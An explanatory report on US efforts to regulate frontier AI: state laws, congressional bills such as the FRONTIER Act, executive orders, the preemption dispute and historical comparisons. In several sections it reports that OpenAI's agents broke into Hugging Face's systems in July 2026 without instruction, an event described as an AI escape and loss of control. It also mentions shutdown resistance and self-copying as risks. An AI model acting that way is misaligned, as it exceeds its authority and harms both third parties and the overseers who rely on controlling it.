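Critics of SB 1047 often said it would burden start-ups. The committee replied in its 2024 analysis that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million in computing power, and that the companies already claimed to do most of what it required. Anthropic, which would have had to bear the costs, called them feasible. This answers the concern about paperwork well, but it is less convincing on liability because a company can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from the Bay Area, feared that developers would leave California or refuse to release models there. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters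 in San Francisco after 11 months of SB 53, but that law is too mild to show what they would have done under SB 1047.

The objection about open models was more serious. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer still controlled, so some critics misread it when they concluded that it would make open models impossible. The August amendments also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model.

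The original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't cause critical harm, which would have been much harder for companies that publish their weights than for companies that don't. Calvin replied that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped someone to cause the harm. Supporters could add that nobody should give away a model capable of helping to kill thousands of people. SB 53 largely avoids the problem, because a developer can publish a safety plan whether or not it publishes the weights.

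The argument about conflicting state duties has lasted longer, and the companies now use it mainly in Washington. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the panel in December that differing state rules cost small businesses the most. He cited a real conflict in online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

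The frontier laws differ, but they mostly don't conflict. New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident and California gives it 15 days, so the company can report to both within 72 hours. It still has to pay lawyers to study two definitions of an incident, but California's revenue threshold exempts small developers from the main duties. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, speaking on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

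Fiefia would accept federal rules on catastrophic risks that cross state lines, including much of what his own bill covers, as long as states keep their authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud. But he rejects a proposal in Congress to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". The National Law Review says such an override has become much less likely since the midterms, and advises companies to keep preparing for the state laws rather than count on Congress to remove them.

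## Congress and the White House: hearings, bills and voluntary agreements

While states were passing laws on frontier models, Congress held hearings, commissioned reports and drafted bills, and two presidents issued executive orders. An executive order is quicker than a statute, but it can only use powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it. As of early December 2026, frontier developers had voluntarily provided most of what the federal government had obtained from them on safety.

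### Hearings and closed forums in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors to check compliance. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. The hearing was unusually friendly, and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency himself.

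On July 25 the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Bengio asked for international coordination and more research on safeguards. Russell wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and recalls of systems that violated the rules. Three years later, OpenAI's agents did break into other computers.

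Three of the six witnesses at these hearings were academics and three worked for companies. None represented workers, consumers or civil rights groups, though other committees heard from some of these groups that year on subjects such as jobs and copyright.

Between September and December 2023, Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed "insight forums" with more than 150 participants in all. Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Hawley objected to inviting the largest technology companies to advise Congress behind closed doors. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, but left Senate committees to write safety rules.

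Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired both hearings, had already used Altman's idea in an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license advanced models. Congress never passed it. By 2025 Altman, who had been the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, opposed it.

### Biden's order and the House task force

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 imposed the first binding federal duty on frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. The order didn't let officials block a release. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' consent.

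Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). California adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 later in 2025, and the main House bill now uses it too.

In the House, Johnson and Jeffries appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chairman. The task force's report that December contained 89 recommendations, most of them modest. The task force preferred to rely on existing regulators and to legislate step by step. On preemption, it described the options and recommended further study.

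The cooperation did not last. When Obernolte produced a comprehensive draft in June 2026, co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The main reason was probably preemption.

### The fight over preemption

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who favoured preempting state laws had little reason to vote to keep the moratorium once it was sure to fail. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it, joined the majority after a compromise he had negotiated to save it collapsed just before the vote. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according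 to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then tried to achieve the same result without Congress. His December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, as did some of Trump's populist supporters. By June 2026, the effort had stalled in the courts, according to the same report.

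An executive order can cost a state money, but it can't cancel a state law by itself, so the White House still needed Congress. In March 2026 it published a framework for legislation. According to AP, the framework called for protecting children, keeping electricity costs down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these concerns catastrophic risk. The administration also wanted federal rules to override state ones. WYSO reported that Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, predicted that month that preemption would be among the hardest issues to negotiate.

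In the first week of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Two days later, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but still let them regulate the models' use. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish their safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

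These developers would also have to hire "independent verification organizations", licensed by CAISI, to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the idea to the audits in the Illinois bill, which the state legislature had just passed. Broadband Breakfast notes that the federal audits and transparency duties would also expire after three years. If Congress failed to renew the law, states would regain their powers but federal oversight would end.

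Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Opponents thought this meant abolishing them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The AFL-CIO and Public Citizen also objected to preempting state laws, while two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

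### The FRONTIER Act

If introduced as a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it into about a dozen smaller bills. Those on research, education and similar subjects cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

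The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The table follows Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
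| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must follow its framework, which must meet minimum federal requirements. This makes the bill stricter than California's SB 53, which lets each company decide how strict its plan is. "Loss of control" of a model also counts as an incident even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's escape of an AI system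 as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers would accept a company's risk mitigation if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justify a large risk, and there is no agreed method for weighing benefits against risks. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the job without some protection, but this much immunity would leave losing their licence as the main penalty for careless work.

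Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He argues that licensing outside verifiers is better than writing technical standards into a statute, because the verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. That is a good reason to keep the details out of the law, but doing so doesn't require a cost-benefit test that sets no limit on risk.

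The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring ten years in prison. The developer could demand a hearing and later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

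This section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. That should appeal to people who worry about informal licensing by the White House. But an administration that gave a different reason, such as export control, could argue that the limit didn't apply.

The bill's override of state laws is narrower than the June draft's. It covers only catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, so California's law on describing training data would mostly survive. The override would probably last longer, because the sponsors' summary doesn't mention the June draft's three-year expiry. The bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers. A lawyer could argue that "new" exempts laws already in force, but the sponsors say in the summary that the clause is aimed at existing laws in California, New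 York and Illinois.

### September 2026

After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace, congressional leaders disagreed about how Congress should respond. Schumer asked on September 14 for a classified briefing for all senators. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to The Straits Times. Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately. Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He proposed that Congress meet with the companies' executives instead. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disagreed and called for a special session.

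Trump called the fears a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His more substantial argument, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, was that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. Hacking is already a crime, but the main federal hacking law punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

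On September 15 ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked Johnson and Jeffries to advance AI legislation immediately. Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu signed despite their quarrel in June. The next day 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote. He cancelled Thursday's votes instead, so the recess began a day early. Sanders and Bannon both called for restrictions that week, but neither controlled what the House voted on.

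Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed an accord with Trump on September 29 in which their companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is legally unenforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but an overseer with no legal powers can do little more than criticize companies publicly. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it might bring a case against a firm that falsely advertised its compliance. A firm that quietly did less than it promised would face much less legal risk.

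The accord resembles the promises seven companies made to Biden in July 2023, which included internal and external testing before release. Outside auditors who can see a company's records would improve on the 2023 promises, if the companies let them publish what they find. AP notes that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

### The main proposals

By November, members of Congress had put forward at least a dozen AI safety proposals. The five in this table show the range. The descriptions come mainly from the bill texts, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and the National Law Review.

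| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | Effect on state laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Commerce Department, US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Overrides state rules on the same subjects | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Secretary of homeland security, who could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | No override described | Lieu (D) and others from both parties |
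| CLAIM Act (draft) | Pay for harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it | Injured parties, by suing | No override | Trahan (D) |
| Cantwell's principles | Meet federal standards, pass an independent audit before release and report incidents | Not yet specified | Probably a federal minimum | Maria Cantwell (D) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Probably the new agency | No override described | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |

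Most of these proposals are compatible. Congress could require audits, a kill switch and liability in the same law, and the incident reports proposed by Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would cover much the same events as those in the FRONTIER Act. But her principles would require audits before release, while under the FRONTIER Act a model could come out before a verifier had finished assessing it. Cantwell matters more than most sponsors because she is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

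The Sanders and Casar ban is harder to combine with the rest, and its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the definition lists several abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The ban would mainly affect future systems if a model must have all of these abilities, but if any one is enough, it could cover models that companies already sell, since OpenAI's agents got into a secured system in July.

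Other bills address parts of the problem. One from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies that make or run the agents. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the ban, plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until Congress has put a list of safeguards in place. Employees who release unauthorised systems would face criminal penalties.

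Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her version would also add disclosure and audits for self-improving AI, and she may proceed without Obernolte. The changes would address the main complaint of the bill's critics on the left, but the bill may lose the support of the Republicans who joined because they wanted a single national standard.

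### The new Congress

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began work on November 19, with Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas as co-chairs. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 26 other founding members. They plan to endorse bills, brief other offices and call in developers and officials after a serious AI incident. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't hold a binding vote on a bill or issue a subpoena.

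Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers it notable that seven of the 26 are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Counting Moran, eight of the 29 members are Republicans. Three of them represent Utah, where the White House had opposed a state AI safety bill in February. But the members agree on little beyond the subject's importance. The caucus includes both Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte.

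Democrats have not decided whether to create a separate AI committee. Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had supported a joint committee of both houses but lost the Democratic leadership election to Schumer on December 1. Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the proposal.

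Congress doesn't yet have the votes to pass a strong law. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If everyone votes, that requires at least 11 Republican senators and, with 259 Democrats in the House, about 31 House Republicans. The new caucus has eight. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concludes that only light regulation could survive Trump's veto, and welcomes that outcome.

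Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as government funding or the yearly defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill over his veto once, after he rejected the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left technology companies' legal immunity in place. But far fewer Republicans would probably defy him over AI audits now than did over the military budget then.

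Investigations are easier because they need neither 60 votes nor the president's approval. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. Compliance is voluntary for now, but from January the same leaders can issue subpoenas. Hearings could at least establish facts that the companies have not published about the incidents of 2026.

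### Why agreement has not produced a law

Many participants in this debate, including company executives, agreed that the government should act. Congress hasn't, and lobbying, fear of China, rivalry between committees and disagreement over the remedy could each explain why. Each explanation implies a different pattern of behavior by Congress.

The industry badly wanted preemption, and Trump and House leaders supported it, but it failed in the budget bill and again in the defence bill. This suggests that lobbying wasn't decisive. Lobbyists are usually better at stopping bills than passing them, so they may still have blocked safety rules. But Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. Even so, these rules didn't reach the House floor. The industry's clearest effect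 was to make preemption the usual condition for a federal law, which many Democrats and some Republicans rejected.

The argument about China explains Johnson's and Trump's statements well. It is a reasonable objection to a moratorium that only Americans would obey, but a weak objection to incident reports, which barely slow anyone down. It also leads some lawmakers to want stricter rules. After November's scandal over Nvidia and chip sales to China, both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Fear of China therefore doesn't prevent regulation of AI companies in general, but it gives leaders who dislike a particular bill a respectable reason not to schedule it.

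Committee rivalry slowed the work. It forced Obernolte and Trahan to cut their draft into pieces, and it threatens the proposed select committee. But the Science Committee approved its pieces within about two months, and they were still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September. House leaders were holding those bills up, or at least giving other business priority. The FRONTIER Act is a different case because it arrived just before the August recess, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

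Disagreement over the remedy is the explanation that best fits Congress's record on AI. Congress can pass laws on AI when members agree on what the law should do. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Trump signed it. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that includes protection for electricity customers from data centre costs. Members who want a law on frontier AI disagree about whether it should replace state laws, whether companies should need permission, and whether anyone should build superintelligence. Even among Democrats, proposals range from federal technical standards to a charter like the ones banks need.

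Timing also made agreement harder. NPR's report, carried by WYSO, found that in September Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber of Congress in January. They had little reason to compromise on preemption if they would have more power over the bill in four months.

The new Congress will provide a better test of what has blocked legislation. If Trahan's revised bill passes the House quickly but then fails in the Senate or Trump vetoes it, the main obstacle was opposition from Republican leaders. If Democrats control the schedule and still can't agree on a text, disagreement over the remedy was the main obstacle. A short bill that required only incident reports and didn't override state laws would be an even better test, because it would avoid the most divisive issue and leave companies that say they support transparency with little to object to.

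## Is action overdue? The arguments and the historical comparisons

Advocates often call government action on AI overdue, but they seldom say when it was due or which action they mean. Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) proposes a modest step, a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Irreplaceable thinks the country already needs a halt to frontier AI development. A person could easily support the commission without supporting the halt.

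How late the government is also depends on which event should have prompted it to act. It is about 75 years late if it should have acted on the first well-known warning, three and a half years late if it should have acted when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and less than five months late if it should have acted when Hugging Face was attacked. Warnings can be wrong, and waiting for damage defeats the purpose of a safety rule, so it is more useful to judge the delay by what officials knew at the time. By that standard, a rule is overdue if lawmakers had good reason to start on it earlier, allowing for the time it takes to write and put into effect.

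### Warnings from Turing to Musk

The idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, said on a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the argument that has aged best in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960): people could in theory criticise anything a machine did, but a machine that worked much faster than they did might finish before they understood it. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face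 only a week after it had ended.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

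Advocates who cite Good should add that he wanted someone to build a superintelligent machine. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Barrat also found that Good changed his mind late in life and came to suspect that "extinction" was a better word than "survival", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

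None of these three men asked for a law, and there was nothing yet to regulate. Their warnings count against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products, but they don't show that the governments of the time neglected anything.

In a speech to the National Governors Association on July 15, 2017, Musk asked American officials to regulate AI. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) quotes him as calling AI a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had never threatened civilisation. Inverse reports him saying that, usually, bad things happen, the public protests, and a regulator is set up many years later over the companies' objections. He also said that regulators would have to slow every company at once, because shareholders would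 object if only theirs slowed down. AI company employees made much the same argument in their letter nine years later.

Even so, a law on frontier models would have been very hard to write in 2017. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only a month before Musk spoke. The most impressive AI programs that summer played board games, and lawmakers might have written rules for those instead. But they could have hired people who understood the technology, which would have been useful whatever kind of AI came next.

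### The advocates' reasons

Many advocates begin by citing the developers' own estimates of the chance of disaster. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. AFP's *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of AI killing everyone over the next decade at more than 10 percent.

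Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Australia, told AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific". He is right that nobody has a record of past cases to calculate them from, and Amodei and Hubinger were estimating different outcomes. But a rough estimate that high is a good reason for someone outside the company to check its work, and Abbass himself wants governments to regulate AI. Before an airliner carries passengers, American aviation regulators require its manufacturer to show that a failure that would destroy it should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No American law requires an AI developer to show that the risk of catastrophe is below any particular level.

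Advocates also argue that AI is advancing faster than Congress can act. "Whatever we do, we have to do it fast," Amodei told senators in July 2023, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI*. By then, members of Congress had introduced more than 20 AI bills, including one to set up a bipartisan national commission. More than three years later, Baird was still asking for such a commission.

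Her precedents are the commissions that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They are mixed evidence that commissions work. By her account, the first drew attention to international terrorism years before most Americans understood the threat, but the attacks still happened. The second started work after the attacks had killed almost 3,000 people. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* adds that past working groups and committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps.

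Social media is the example that politicians use most. Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) lists it among the failures that Congress must not repeat, as Blumenthal did in 2023. But Congress did pass an early law on the subject in 1996, eight years before Facebook began. That law, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal and Hawley have proposed denying AI companies that protection. If they are right about Section 230, social media also shows that an early law can be bad and still last for decades.

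Another argument is that rules get harder to impose with time. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, people depend on it too much to change it easily. AI is moving towards the second stage. Trump regards the industry as an engine of the stock market, according to AP. The physicist Se-jung Oh notes in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* that semiconductor shares fell in September 2026 on fears that a slowdown would delay investment.

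Delay has made strict rules more expensive but perhaps easier to pass. Nat Purser, who supports mandatory audits, told AP in December that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed laws.

### How far AI moved in 867 days

AI changed quickly while lawmakers deliberated. Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on safety plans and incident reports, on September 29, 2025, 867 days after Altman testified to the Senate on May 16, 2023.

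METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Two doublings would raise a 30-minute time horizon to two hours. If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(867/D) over the 867 days.

METR's long-run trend, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. Over 867 days, that is about 4.2 doublings, or roughly an 18-fold increase. For the years since 2023, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days with its newer set of tasks and 165 days with its older one. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives two slightly different estimates.

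| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 867 days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 207 days | 4.2 | 18 times |
| Poleg's chart, all years | 188 days | 4.6 | 24 times |
| METR, since 2023, older tasks | 165 days | 5.3 | 38 times |
| METR, since 2023, newer tasks | 131 days | 6.6 | 98 times |
| Poleg's chart, since 2023 | 129 days | 6.7 | 105 times |

The results vary this much because growth is exponential, so a modest change in the doubling time makes a large difference over 867 days. The long-run trend includes several slower years before Altman testified. The trends since 2023 fit the period better, but they are based on fewer models and extend past the date Newsom signed the law.

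We can also compare two models directly instead of using the trends. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released two months before the hearing, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released the month before SB 53 became law, had a time horizon of 214 minutes. That is 61 times as long, or about 50 times if METR's later correction lowered GPT-5's score by the full 20 percent. I would use this range of about 50 to 61 rather than 18 or 98.

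These figures don't show that AI became 50 times more dangerous or more useful. A model that fails half the time can't be relied on to do an employee's job, and Poleg notes that the measure covers test tasks, not every real job. How slow the government looks also depends as much on which action is counted as on which trend is used. Biden's executive order imposed reporting duties only 167 days after Altman testified, which is less than one doubling time on the long-run trend, but Congress has gone almost 1,300 days without passing a comprehensive law on frontier models.

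The calculation is most useful to people who write laws. If a bill takes two years to pass and take effect, even the slowest of these trends implies that the best models will by then have a time horizon at least ten times longer. Lawmakers should therefore give an agency the power to update technical terms and avoid describing current models in detail.

### Aircraft, cars, DNA and nuclear power

Advocates and opponents both compare AI with earlier technologies. The table gives two defensible measures of the wait for rules for each technology.

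| Technology | A common way to count | Wait | Another way to count | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | First powered flight (1903) to the federal Air Commerce Act (1926) | 23 years | First flight to Connecticut's law on aircraft and pilots (1911) | 8 years |
| Car safety | First American cars (1890s) to the federal safety act (1966) | About 70 years | Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) to the same act | Under 1 year |
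| Recombinant DNA | First experiments and warnings (1973) to federal research guidelines (1976) | 3 years | First experiments to a federal statute on its safety | Congress never passed one |
| Nuclear power | First reactor (1942) to the Atomic Energy Act (1946) | 4 years | First large civilian power plant (1957) to the law on licensing private reactors (1954) | Minus 3 years |
| Frontier AI | ChatGPT (2022) to SB 53 (2025) | Under 3 years | Turing's talk (1951) to SB 53 | 74 years |

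By the common count, the first AI statute took less time to arrive than the first statutes for aircraft or cars, and about as long as the guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. This counts against the claim that government has been unusually slow. Advocates of faster action would reply that AI also develops faster than aircraft did. That is true, but their argument then rests on measurements of AI's progress, and the history adds little.

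The history of car regulation fits Musk's account of how regulation happens. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress passed the 1966 act, although states had licensed drivers and set speed limits decades earlier. One person quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* expected the same of AI, saying history suggests nothing will happen "until the AI starts killing people".

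Recombinant DNA and nuclear power don't fit that account. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar the next year to agree on precautions, and had federal guidelines by 1976. They were a small group, mostly at universities, with few investors. The guidelines applied only to laboratories that took money from the National Institutes of Health. Nuclear technology began as a secret government monopoly, so Congress could write the licensing rules before it let private companies in. AI companies have investors, competitors and hundreds of millions of customers, and their technology did not begin as a government monopoly.

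Aviation seems the closest match to AI. It was a private industry with obvious commercial promise, states regulated it first, and the companies urged Congress to pass the 1926 act because they thought the public wouldn't fly until it trusted the aircraft. But a crash harms only the people on board and nearby, so Congress could wait 23 years and learn from accidents.

Four hand-picked cases can't establish how long government normally takes. An advocate of regulation could add the American drug law of 1938, which Congress passed after a medicine killed more than 100 people, while an opponent could choose the British law of 1865, which held back British motoring for years by requiring someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. People also remember technologies that did great harm and forget those whose critics were wrong. To avoid these biases, a historian would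 have to list every technology that prominent experts once called dangerous, including those that turned out to be harmless, and decide which events start and end the count of years before looking up the dates.

### The case for waiting

The best general argument for waiting is that early rules turn bad guesses into law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules written for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The American threshold of 10^26 training operations dates from 2023, when the size of a training run was a fair guide to what a model could do. Developers have since improved their models in other ways, such as letting them reason longer before they answer.

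This objection is strong against detailed safety standards but applies much less to incident reports, which require hardly any guesses about how the technology will develop. Governments can also loosen a rule that turns out to be too strict. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the DNA guidelines within a few years as the experiments proved safer than biologists had feared. Section 230 suggests that changing a rule is harder for Congress than for an agency, so it would help to put an expiry date in the law.

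Some Republicans want government to start by letting the private sector compete and grow, as Representative Roger Williams of Texas told Reuters. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia disagreed in the same report. He wants fast action, even though he calls talk of human extinction "over the top". He worries about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital, and doesn't want Congress to wait for an incident before working out a fix.

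Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* quotes Trump's claim that government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. The claim is stronger than his critics usually admit. Victims can sue a careless company, and in June his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to take models offline. But lawsuits come after the damage, and export controls depend on what whoever is president wants. Neither gives the public regular information about what the models have done.

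Another objection is that rules would help the leading companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump asked in September when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Baird also thinks it is abnormal for an industry to seek its own regulation, though she concludes that the danger must be real. The aviation companies of the 1920s are a counterexample to both views. They wanted rules because they expected to profit from them, and the rules still made flying safer. Waiting doesn't remove the companies' advantage either. In 2017 no company had a frontier model to protect, but by 2026 OpenAI was rich and influential enough to help word the letter about slowing its own work.

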